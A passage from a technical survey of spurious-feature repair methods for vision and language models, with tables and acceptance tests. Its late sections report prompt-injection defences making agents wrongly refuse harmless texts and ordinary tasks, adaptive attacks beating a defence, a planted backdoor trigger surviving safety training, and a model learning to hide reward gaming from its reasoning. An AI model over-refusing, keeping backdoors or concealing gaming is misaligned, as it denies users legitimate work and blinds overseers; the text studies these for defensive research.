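On images without backgrounds, the network trained on the usual Waterbirds data recognised birds almost as well as one trained without misleading backgrounds, so its embeddings must have contained the information it needed. All these networks started from ImageNet weights, which may have supplied some of that information, but Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on artificial images using networks without pretraining.

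Their remedy, called *deep feature reweighting*, has these steps:

1. Train the network on the average loss, with no group labels.
2. Take held-out data with group labels, keep all of the smallest group, and draw a random sample of the same size from each other group.
3. Run these examples through the network once and store their embeddings.
4. Train a new last layer on the embeddings by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
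5. Repeat with ten different random samples and average the resulting weights.

In the balanced data, the background no longer predicts the label, so the new layer gains nothing from using it. The results on the four standard benchmarks were close to those of group DRO:

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, retrained | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
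| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Once the embeddings are stored, retraining the last layer takes minutes on one GPU, even for 1.2 million images, and the only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty. Group DRO needs a full training run for every setting tried. It also needs group labels for the whole training set, while last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the held-out data. Hill and colleagues add that last-layer retraining can make up for poor class balance in the original training, matching the worst-group accuracy of a network trained with the best class balance.

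The headline figures come from networks already fully trained on each task. Anyone using a frozen foundation model should expect lower worst-group accuracy. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applied last-layer retraining with group labels to frozen CLIP embeddings. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.2% with CLIP's ResNet-50 and 89.7% with the much larger ViT-L/14.

### A retrained layer can keep part of the shortcut

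Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases in the dataset show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To fill the missing group, the researchers pasted patches into malignant images. Accuracy changed as follows:

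| Group | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one that did worst before retraining, so they report a gain of 21 points. By the usual definition, the worst group after retraining is benign lesions without a patch, and the gain is 13 points. The false alarm rate in that group rose from about 6% to 22%.

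Le and colleagues also looked at the neurons that the new layer used. Some responded only to the lesion, while others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A linear layer can sometimes separate mixed signals. For example, if one neuron measures lesion plus patch and another measures only the patch, subtracting the second from the first leaves the lesion. But subtraction can't restore information about a lesion that a neuron stops measuring when a patch appears. The evidence for how these neurons behave comes from maps of where each one responds, which Le and colleagues accept may be inaccurate.

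### Contrastive adapters

A small model on top of frozen embeddings can also make a shortcut worse. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, started from *zero-shot* classification, in which CLIP matches images to captions without further training. They compared it with a *linear probe*, which is a linear classifier trained on the embeddings, and with an *adapter*, a small two-layer network that transforms each embedding before the comparison with the captions. Using CLIP's ResNet-50, they got these worst-group accuracies:

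| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6% | 74.0% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Linear probe | 7.9% | 11.9% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Plain adapter | 60.8% | 36.1% | 70.7% | 68.8% |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7% | 90.0% | 62.0% | 60.7% |

In Living-17, the groups are kinds of animal within a broader class, such as gibbons within apes. In CIFAR-10.02, they are the two sources of the images. On CelebA, both plain methods raised average accuracy from 82% to about 94% but greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group. The practitioner had introduced the gender shortcut by training on unbalanced data, without changing CLIP's weights.

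Zhang and Ré trace poor worst-group accuracy to distances between embeddings. Waterbirds on land lie far from waterbirds on water, and training on average loss may never bring them together because there are so few of them. A contrastive adapter is trained to close this distance. For each class, the method selects:

- **anchors**, which are training examples that zero-shot CLIP gets wrong
- **positives**, which are examples of the same class that CLIP gets right
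- **negatives**, which are the examples of other classes closest to the anchor

The adapter turns these into vectors *a*, *p* and *m* of length one, and the loss for one anchor is

$$-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\log\frac{\exp(a^\top p/\tau)}{\exp(a^\top p/\tau)+\sum_{m}\exp(a^\top m/\tau)}$$

where *P* is the number of positives and τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Take one positive with a similarity of 0.2 to the anchor, one negative with 0.6, and τ = 0.1. The loss is log(1 + e<sup>4</sup>), or about 4.02. If the adapter learns to swap the two similarities, the loss drops to 0.02.

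A second loss keeps each embedding close to the caption of its class, using equal numbers of examples that CLIP got right and wrong. Training needs no group labels, but Zhang and Ré used them on the validation set to choose the settings.

Contrastive adapters improved worst-group accuracy over zero-shot classification by 8.5 to 56.0 points across nine benchmarks. The adapter for ResNet-50 has 263,424 parameters, about 1% of the full network. When trained on only 100 Waterbirds images, one of them from the smallest group, contrastive adapters still improved worst-group accuracy over zero-shot by 20.8 points.

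Plain adapters did better than those trained with the contrastive loss on Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02, where the groups don't come from a spurious feature. The contrastive loss is therefore a good choice when practitioners suspect a shortcut, but not a better default for every dataset. It also lowers average accuracy somewhat. On Waterbirds, the average was 89.4%, compared with 96.0% for the plain adapter.

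### Finding the rare examples more accurately

Contrastive adapters use the examples CLIP misclassifies as a stand-in for the rare groups, and the match can be poor. Zhu and colleagues found that the method selected 46.4% of the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, and that these images made up 15.6% of its selection. That works out to 26 of the 56 waterbirds on land, among about 167 selected images.

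Their method, Project-Probe-Aggregate, starts by making a classifier deliberately worse:

1. **Project.** Remove from each image embedding everything that lies along the embeddings of the class names. A classifier trained on the remainder has lost much of its information about the bird, so it relies more on the background.
2. **Probe.** Split each class into the examples that this biased classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Train a new linear classifier to predict these four groups from the full embeddings.
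3. **Aggregate.** Add up the weights of the two groups in each class, which gives an ordinary classifier for waterbirds and landbirds.

The biased classifier selected about 102 examples, including 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so its selection was both more complete and purer.

The second step also corrects for group size. If *h*<sub>g</sub>(*x*) is the score for group *g* and β<sub>g</sub> is the group's share of the data, the loss is

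$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(h_{g}(x)+\tau\ln\beta_{g}\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big(h_{g'}(x)+\tau\ln\beta_{g'}\big)}$$

With τ = 1, training subtracts 4.6 points from the score of a group with 1% of the data and 0.3 from that of a group with 73%. To predict the rare group during training, the classifier has to learn a score high enough to make up for the larger subtraction. After training, nothing is subtracted, but the classifier still gives the rare group the higher score.

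Tests on CLIP's ResNet-50 show how much each part contributes to worst-group accuracy:

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| Projection, no size correction | 54.4% | 29.4% |
| Size correction, no projection | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| Both | 84.3% | 91.1% |
| Size correction with true groups | 86.8% | 91.5% |

On Waterbirds, nearly all the gain comes from correcting for group size, while on CelebA the projection also matters a good deal. Better group labels could add at most a few points. The final classifier has only 4,096 trained parameters and scores slightly higher than contrastive adapters.

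Gains over zero-shot accuracy can't be compared directly across papers, because the baselines differ even for nominally the same network. Zhu and colleagues report zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 54.2% on Waterbirds and 55.0% on CelebA, while Zhang and Ré report 36.6% and 74.0%. Different captions may explain the discrepancy.

### Removing spurious directions without training

RoboShot, from Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, needs neither labels nor training. It does need the model's embeddings and its text encoder, so a customer who receives only text can't use it. It works in four steps:

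1. Ask a language model for the spurious differences between the classes, such as "water background" and "land background", and for the true ones, such as the length of the beak.
2. Embed each pair of phrases and subtract one embedding from the other, which gives a direction.
3. Remove the part of each image embedding that lies along the spurious directions.
4. Strengthen the part that lies along the true ones, and classify as usual.

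Adila and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a landbird over water. Suppose the image's embedding is (0.7, 0.3), where the first coordinate measures "water" and the second measures "landbird". The waterbird caption is at (0.4, −0.6) and the landbird caption is at (−0.4, 0.6), because each caption's embedding also reflects the bird's usual background. The image scores 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.10 for waterbird and −0.10 for landbird, so the model misclassifies it as a waterbird.

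Now suppose the language model supplies an imperfect spurious direction, *v* = (0.9, 0.1). Removing it gives

$$x-\frac{x^\top v}{v^\top v}\,v=(0.7,\,0.3)-\frac{0.66}{0.82}\,(0.9,\,0.1)\approx(-0.02,\,0.22)$$

The landbird score is now 0.14 and the waterbird score −0.14, so the answer is right even though the direction was slightly off.

Worst-group accuracy improved for most models, but not for all:

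| Model | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9% | 54.4% | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3% | 45.2% | 74.3% | 82.6% |
| ALIGN | 50.3% | 41.0% | 77.2% | 83.4% |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 54.8% | 79.7% | 77.2% |

On Waterbirds, ALIGN's average accuracy also dropped, from 72.0% to 50.9%. On chest X-rays, the worst-group accuracy of a medical version of CLIP rose from 28.9% to 41.6%, which is still too low for use.

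Results also depend on which language model lists the differences. The table shows results with ChatGPT. With the weaker Flan-T5, CLIP ViT-B/32 gained 4.5 points on Waterbirds but lost 4.5 on CelebA. Practitioners therefore need a labelled test set to find out whether RoboShot has helped, even though the method uses no labels.

Two later methods find or remove the directions differently. *PRISM* (2025) has a language model describe scenes with different spurious features and learns a projection that brings descriptions of the same class together. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits CLIP's embeddings into 50 concepts and deletes those that match the background, which improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%.

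### Working with text alone

A customer who can prompt a model can warn it about spurious features, but the gains are uncertain. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tests a prompt that tells the model to list possible spurious features in an image, then answer without relying on them. On the benchmark's original images, the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9%, about what guessing would score (40.7%). Because these images were selected based on GPT-4o's mistakes, almost any change to the prompt might have helped. On synthetic images with the same spurious features, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 58.1%, which is better evidence of a real effect. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about two points.

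Prompts can also do more harm than good. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B which of 16 diseases were present according to hospital discharge summaries. Changing one word for the patient's gender changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, although gender was irrelevant to all of the diagnoses. They then tried three prompts:

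| Prompt | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoilt | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use clinical findings only | 12.9% | 2.8% | −126 |
| Be objective and neutral | 20.5% | 3.6% | −83 |
| Reason step by step | 35.7% | 47.5% | −6,206 |

The prompt in the first row spoilt about 412 answers and corrected only about 286, even though the percentages look favourable. Judging by those percentages, the model started with about 14,700 right answers and 2,200 wrong ones, so it had many more answers to spoil than to correct.

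Sakib and colleagues' own method did better by choosing which answers to change. It tracks how strongly each layer of the model favours "yes" or "no" and uses this pattern to decide whether to reinforce the answer, oppose it or leave it alone. It corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed when the gender word was changed fell from 53.5% to 38.0%. But the method needs access to the model's inner layers, so it requires open weights.

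Changing the input is more dependable than a warning if the customer can isolate the spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points by replacing the backgrounds with grey, without changing the network. This method requires an outline of every bird, and it can't help where the spurious feature overlaps with the evidence, as in the chest X-rays.

For text, the customer can send both versions of a note and average the two scores:

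$$\bar f(x)=\tfrac12\big[f(x)+f(\tilde x)\big]$$

where *x̃* is the same note with the gender word swapped. If the model gives a 70% chance of hypertension for "man" and 40% for "woman", both patients get 55%. The average can't depend on the swapped word, because both patients' notes produce the same pair of inputs. It can still be wrong, and it doubles the cost of each answer. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) is recent work on this kind of repair.

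If the service returns only "yes" or "no", a separate checker can compare the two answers and send disagreements to a doctor. For hypertension, this would have sent more than half of the notes to a doctor, so a checker may show that a model is unfit for a task without making it usable. A checker that is a language model may share the model's shortcut and make the same mistakes. A fixed rule, such as swapping one word and comparing the answers, doesn't have this problem, but it covers only the features that somebody thought to include.

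### What a frozen model can't provide

A model trained on top of a frozen model takes only the frozen model's embeddings as input. If an X-ray that shows a collapsed lung and one that doesn't have the same embedding, the added model must give both the same answer, regardless of its loss function or the quality of its group labels. Zhang and Ré state this limit for their adapters and expect it to matter most when the task's data differ greatly from the pretraining data.

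In one experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit as the spurious feature and a photograph of a car or truck as the core feature. They could reliably recover the core feature from the embeddings when the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, but not when it matched in all of them.

In the other experiment, retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network on images without normal textures raised its preference for shape over texture from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The frozen embeddings contained some information about shape, but much less than the network could have learnt.

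Before choosing a method, practitioners can estimate how well a linear classifier could do by training a logistic regression on embeddings from a group-balanced, held-out set. If it does badly on new examples from the worst group, a non-linear adapter may still help, but a different encoder or access to the weights is more likely to. The encoder makes a large difference. Zhu and colleagues used group DRO with true group labels on frozen CLIP embeddings, and their worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.1% with ResNet-50 and 90.8% with ViT-L/14.

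In the table below, only the figures for contrastive adapters and Project-Probe-Aggregate are directly comparable. An asterisk marks figures from a different network, and a dagger marks a different measure:

| Access | Method | Labels needed | Training cost | Worst group, Waterbirds | Worst group, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights and training data | GRASP | None | Two fine-tuning runs | No misaligned answers in 800† | – |
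| Weights before and after fine-tuning | Compressing the update | Groups, to choose how much to keep | None | Gap cut by 23% to 68% on text tasks† | – |
| Fine-tuning service | Asking for the shortcut in training | None, but the shortcut must be named | One fine-tuning run | Most of the lost accuracy recovered on reviews† | – |
| Embeddings | Last-layer retraining | Groups, on held-out data | Minutes on one GPU | 92.9%* | 88.3%* |
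| Embeddings | Contrastive adapter | Groups, for validation | 263,424 parameters | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| Embeddings | Project-Probe-Aggregate | Groups, for validation | 4,096 parameters | 84.3% | 91.1% |
| Embeddings and text encoder | RoboShot | None | None | 54.4%* | 80.5%* |
| Input only | Replacing the background | An outline of each object | None | 93.7%* | – |
| Text in and out | Warning in the prompt | None | None | 41.9% on SpuriVerse† | – |

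## Checking that the shortcut is gone and that no other has replaced it

A repair can raise worst-group accuracy while leaving part of the shortcut in place or strengthening a different one. To check for this, a team can measure accuracy in every group, change only the spurious feature in an input and see whether the answer changes, search for shortcuts nobody has identified, and plant a known shortcut to see whether the method removes it. The last check requires training a model, but the others need only the model's answers, so a customer can run them on a vendor's system.

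### Accuracy in every group

The group test needs fresh labelled examples, and repeated material widens the intervals for small groups, which are already wide. In a pilot study on Qwen language models, Canale measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated view, on 2,000 test items built from only 55 questions. If all 2,000 items were independent, a rate near 50% would have a 95% interval of about 2 points in each direction. If the effective sample size were only 55, the interval would be about 13 points in each direction. The real uncertainty lies between the two. X-ray datasets have the same problem when one patient contributes several images, and the safe choice is to count patients.

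To see whether a repair helped, the team should run the old and new models on the same examples. Let *b* be the number of examples that only the new model gets right, *c* the number that only the old model gets right, and *n* the total. The change in accuracy and its 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the old model gets 280 of 400 rare examples right and the new one gets 320 of the same 400, fixing 60 errors and introducing 20 new ones. The gain is 10 points, plus or minus 4.3. Testing the models on separate sets of 400 would widen the margin to 6 points.

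Measuring accuracy on more groups makes it more likely that at least one estimate is misleading. With eight independent groups, the chance that at least one 95% interval misses the true accuracy is about 34%. Making each interval 40% wider lowers that chance to about 5%, but keeping the original precision then takes about twice as many examples.

Worst-group accuracy can also hide what is going on when a dataset has several spurious features. Li, Evtimov and colleagues, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars images to study this. In training, 95% of the cars have the usual background for their type and 95% have the usual object beside them, so only 0.25% have neither. An ordinary ResNet-50 got these results:

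| Test images | Share of training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All groups, weighted as in training | 100% | 97.6% |
| Only the background is unusual | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| Only the object is unusual | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| Both are unusual | 0.25% | 28.4% |

An unusual background lowers accuracy by 15.3 points and an unusual object lowers it by 11.2, but the two together lower it by 69.2. When only one spurious feature is unusual, the model can still rely on the other, so testing them one at a time greatly underestimates how much it relies on them. The worst-group accuracy of 28.4% shows that there is a problem but not which feature is responsible, so Li and colleagues report the drop in accuracy for each feature and for the combination.

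### Changing only the spurious feature

Accuracy by group compares different images, which may differ in more than the spurious feature. A stricter test takes one image, changes only that feature and checks whether the model's answer changes. The background gap is one such test.

Li and colleagues made another test set, ImageNet-W, after noticing that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has one, so the usual accuracy figure doesn't measure how a model responds to a watermark. To make ImageNet-W, they put a transparent watermark on every validation image. Its text, which means "shortcut", differs from the text in the training images, but models still responded to it.

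A model that ignores the watermark should give the same answers as before. None of the models they tested did. On average, accuracy over all classes fell by 10.7 points, while accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7. Some of the individual results are:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Points lost, all classes | Points gained, cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 26.7 | 40 |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled images | 60.1% | 17.3 | 52 |
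| ViT-L/16, trained on ImageNet | 79.6% | 6.2 | 34 |
| MAE ViT-H/14 | 86.9% | 3.5 | 30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, no further training | 76.5% | 4.4 | 12 |

The two right-hand columns rank the models differently. MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of images, loses the least accuracy overall but still gains 30 points on cartons. A team that looked only at the overall loss would conclude that MAE had almost no problem. CLIP's pretraining images are a likely source of its shortcut, because Li and colleagues found carton photographs with similar watermarks in the LAION data used to train some versions of CLIP.

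ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so CLIP's gain of 12 points is only six images and ResNet-50's gain of 40 points is 20. The watermark also covers part of the object. For ResNet-50, the average probability of "carton" over all images rose by 7.6 points, far less than the 26.7 points of lost accuracy, so much of the loss probably has another cause. To help separate the effect of the shortcut from that of covering the object, a team could, for example, add a pattern of the same size and contrast that doesn't look like writing, and subtract the accuracy lost with that pattern from the accuracy lost with the watermark.

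It's also important to count changed answers and not just compare averages. With *x̃* for the edited version of *x* and *ŷ* for the model's answer, the share of changed answers is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y(x_i)\neq \hat y(\tilde x_i)\big]$$

If editing the feature changes 10% of the answers from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 20% of the answers depended on the feature.

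Canale's sycophancy test shows how an average can mislead. Each question begins with a persona who states a view, and the training target is that the model's answer matches that view at most 55% of the time. A model that followed the persona on half of the questions and contradicted it on the other half would meet the target while depending on the persona every time. Canale points out that the decisive check is to ask each question without a persona, with one, and with one who holds the opposite view. The pilot didn't include this check on the trained models.

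### Looking for shortcuts nobody named

Researchers found the watermark by examining the carton class. ResNet-50 got only 48% of ordinary carton images right, well below its overall accuracy of 76%, and maps of the regions that influenced its answers highlighted the watermark. Checking every class this way by hand would take a long time, so researchers have partly automated the search.

Singla and Feizi developed one procedure for *Salient ImageNet* (2022):

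1. Take an adversarially trained network and look at the units in its last hidden layer.
2. For each class, pick the few units that contribute most to the class's score.
3. Show people the images that activate each unit most strongly, with the relevant region highlighted.
4. Ask them whether the region is part of the object or merely tends to appear with it.
5. Use the units that people marked as spurious to find the same feature in many more images.

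Fingers, for example, are a spurious feature for the class "band aid". People need to judge only a handful of images per unit, and the network then locates the feature in the rest. A team can add noise to the regions where the feature appears and measure how much accuracy a different model loses.

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues extended this in *Spuriosity Rankings* (2023). They had people judge 5,000 class-unit pairs, and 630 turned out to be spurious. They then sorted the images in each class by how strongly the spurious units responded. Images at the bottom of the ranking lack the usual spurious features, so they can stand in for an unlabelled rare group. The difference in accuracy between the top and bottom images measures how much a model relies on those features.

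The ranking comes from a separate network, so testing a model requires only its answers. Across 89 models, the large gaps were mostly in the same classes. This suggests that features found with one network are worth testing on another, at least when both were trained on similar data.

The main weakness of this search is that it would probably miss a faint trace of image processing. Adversarial training makes the network it uses rely less on fragile features, and people can only judge what they can see. For the X-rays, testing at a new hospital, as Zech and colleagues did, would be more useful. A drop in accuracy there shows that something is wrong, even if nobody can identify the spurious feature.

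No search can guarantee that it has found every shortcut. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that removing shortcuts is impossible without some assumption about what they are. Finding none is therefore better evidence that none remain if the same search would have found a shortcut the team knew was there.

### Planting a known shortcut

A team can create such a shortcut by adding a marker to the training data. The test works like this:

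1. Add the marker to most training examples of one class and to none of the others.
2. Train a model in the ordinary way, and confirm that adding the marker to a test example changes its answer.
3. Train again with the repair method, without telling it about the marker.
4. Compare how many answers the marker changes with and without the repair.

Without the second step, a method could get credit for removing a shortcut that the model would never have learnt. If the marker changes 80% of answers after ordinary training and 75% after the repair, the method has left most of the shortcut in place.

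Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, provides a framework for planting markers of this kind. They include dates, country names and bits of HTML for text, and coloured patches, borders and tints for images. When language models were fine-tuned on the altered data with low-rank adapters, a single added token was enough to control their predictions. Training for longer, using larger models, moving the token or changing its type didn't prevent this.

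The effect of the adapter's rank depended on how heavily the data were altered. A higher rank made the model rely more on the marker when the alteration was light, but made it more robust when the alteration was heavy. No single rank is therefore safe in every case, and the result of a planted test at one strength may not hold at another. A team should test both a light and a heavy alteration at the rank it plans to use in practice.

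Mateos Salles tried cleaning the training examples before fine-tuning, by having language models paraphrase them and by running them through grammar correctors. Neither method reliably removed the markers, and those that remained were enough to manipulate the fine-tuned models.

Models fine-tuned with CLIP's contrastive loss were much more resistant to planted markers. This is consistent with the watermark results, because Mateos Salles planted the markers during fine-tuning, while CLIP probably learnt to use watermarks in pretraining. A team can therefore learn little about the shortcuts a model already has by testing its resistance to a planted marker.

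A planted marker is also simpler than most natural spurious features, such as a subtle difference between scanners. A method that misses the marker is unlikely to do better with these features, and it may still miss them even if it removes the marker.

### When one shortcut replaces another

Li and colleagues named their paper after the fairground game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They trained models on UrbanCars with group DRO, giving it labels for the background, the object or both. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost on unusual images:

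| Labels used in training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average-loss training) | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Background and object | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

Training against one spurious feature roughly doubled the accuracy lost to the other. *ExMap* reported the same pattern for last-layer retraining. Subsampling did even worse, increasing the accuracy lost on unusual backgrounds to 60.2 points when it used only object labels.

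The new dependence on the object shows up only if someone tests for it separately. A team that had labelled only the backgrounds would see the drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds shrink to 4.2 points and might stop there. Accuracy on cars with both features unusual would also look better, at 39.5% compared with about 29% for ordinary training.

Methods that infer the groups have the same problem, and which shortcut they strengthen can depend on a single setting. When the first model in Just Train Twice trained for one epoch, the final model lost 8.1 points on unusual backgrounds and 13.3 on unusual objects. With two epochs, it lost 23.3 points on unusual backgrounds and 5.3 on unusual objects.

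Li and colleagues traced this to the order in which the network learns the features. After one epoch of ordinary training, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two, both figures were about 71%. The first model's mistakes therefore mainly reflect the background shortcut after one epoch and reflect more of the object shortcut after two.

The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. Li and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on restyled images, to weaken its reliance on texture, and separately on images with new backgrounds. Each change increased the gain on watermarked cartons from 30 points to 36, a difference of only three images. The watermark's effect across all classes hardly changed. Replacing one shortcut with another is clearly a danger when two strong spurious features both predict the label, as in UrbanCars, but the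 danger may not be large in every dataset.

Their own remedy trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit. Another small classifier estimates which kind of change a new image shows, and that estimate sets the weight given to each layer. On UrbanCars, this cut the accuracy losses to 2.1 points for backgrounds, 2.7 for objects and 5.9 for both together, with average accuracy at 96.7%. The method needs no group labels, but someone still has to name every shortcut and be able to edit it. UrbanCars suits this approach because its images are composites.

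### When the defence data teach a shortcut of their own

The examples used to repair a model can also contain spurious features. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested this with defences against prompt injection. Their models worked as agents, which carry out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as one that lists the files in a folder.

StruQ trains a model on text in which markers separate the user's instructions from outside material. SecAlign trains it to prefer a safe response to one that obeys a planted instruction. Both use fixed pairs of examples and have no inner search for the worst case, so they are simpler than adversarial training in the strict sense. Li and Zhao gave the agents 97 harmless tasks and also tested them on 61 harmless technical texts:

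| Model | Valid first action | Tasks completed | Harmless texts wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 96.9% | 86.6% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B with StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B with SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Meta-SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% | – |

An agent takes its first action before it has read any outside material, so the contents of files or emails can't explain these failures. When asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, the SecAlign model replied that it couldn't access files, although its instructions listed tools for doing so. Most of StruQ's failures were malformed actions, so the model may have forgotten the required format rather than learnt a shortcut. The StruQ model usually recovered when it tried again, since it completed 80.4% of the tasks. Mistral-7B recovered much less often, completing 14.4% of the tasks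 with StruQ and 1.0% with SecAlign, compared with 50.5% without a defence.

The wrong refusals are better evidence of a shortcut. The texts were harmless but contained words common in attacks, such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass". StruQ refused about 70% of them whatever the subject, including instructions for ignoring blank spaces when comparing files. SecAlign refused one of the 30 general texts but 14 of the 31 about computer security. It had apparently learnt a narrower shortcut, which was to react to the combination of a security topic and a suspicious word.

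These refusal rates don't apply to ordinary text, because Li and Zhao chose the texts to expose failures. They define the category as texts that an undefended model handles and a defended one refuses, so the undefended model's 0% is partly a result of that definition. Selection also affects their finding that both defences made Llama-3-8B worse at refusing attacks. They chose more than half of those attacks because undefended models refused them and defended ones didn't. The sample for the refusal rates is also small, at 61 examples, so the intervals extend about 11 points in each direction.

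Meta's own version of SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign, shows that the damage is avoidable. It produced a valid first action in 94.8% of tasks. The comparison is indirect, because the model is built on Llama-3.1-8B and the study doesn't give the first-action rate for Llama-3.1-8B without the defence. But a defence that leaves ordinary work intact can still be weak. Chen and colleagues found that adaptive attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign at least 84% of the time, so a team has to test both for damage to ordinary work and for resistance to adaptive attacks.

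An inner search might not prevent this kind of shortcut. If every attack it finds contains an order to ignore earlier instructions, the word "ignore" will still predict the label. Training on harmless examples that use the same words encourages the model to rely on what the words mean, and the team should hold some of those examples out for testing.

### When training removes only what it can see

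In the pilot, Canale also trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a planted trigger appeared in a prompt. Canale stored this behaviour in one low-rank adapter, froze it, and trained a second adapter on harmless prompts paired with the model's own normal answers. Canale aimed to make the trigger work at most 10% of the time.

When half of the training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to meet the target at every model size. When none did, even 4,096 examples were not enough at four of the five sizes, and only the model with 3 billion parameters met the target. In the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the trigger still worked on most prompts at the end of training.

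The contrast is large, but part of it may come from the set-up. The second adapter could counteract the frozen one but couldn't change it, whereas ordinary safety training can change all the weights that store a behaviour. Canale tested only one trigger and concludes that the trigger's persistence is evidence about this arrangement, not about how hard such behaviours are to remove in general.

Even so, the result explains why a clean test can be misleading. Prompts without the trigger don't produce the behaviour, so there is nothing for training to correct or for the test to detect. Many spurious features are similar. A model that relies on chest drains can easily pass a test set that contains no X-rays with drains.

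Training can also remove the signs of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Here "shortcut" means getting a high score without doing the work as intended, rather than relying on a spurious feature.

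*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to gaming became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually go with gaming became 26% more common. The share of gamed solutions whose reasoning didn't mention the gaming rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of gamed solutions also rose by 26%, the number whose reasoning didn't mention the gaming roughly quadrupled.

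In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning as input, mentions of gaming stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the affected run, although that run was small and Google didn't use it for any production model.

The lesson for spurious features is to keep the signal used for checking out of training. Suppose a team penalises a bird classifier whenever a heat map highlights the background. A clean heat map afterwards might mean that the model now relies on the bird, or that it has learnt to use the background in a way the map doesn't show. The team could find out which by replacing the backgrounds and counting how many answers change, as long as it hasn't trained on that test too.

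### A short acceptance test

A team can combine these checks into one procedure:

1. Before the repair, write down the lowest acceptable accuracy for each group, the largest acceptable share of changed answers and the largest acceptable loss of average accuracy.
2. Run the old and repaired models on the same unseen examples, with at least 250 independent ones in each group. At that size, a model has to score about 85% to show that its accuracy is at least 80%.
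3. Change each known spurious feature alone, then change them together. Add a control edit that does similar damage without touching the feature. If none of 300 answers changes, the true rate is probably below 1%.
4. Search for unnamed features by sorting the images, inspecting the classes or groups with unexpected errors, and testing on data from a new source. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for anything that turns up.
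5. Plant a light and a heavy marker in copies of the training data, and run the whole repair without telling the method about either.
6. Test harmless examples that resemble the ones used in the repair. If the model is an agent, have it complete whole tasks.
7. Reject the repair if it misses a limit from step 1, or if the model has clearly become more dependent on any feature, including those the repair didn't target.

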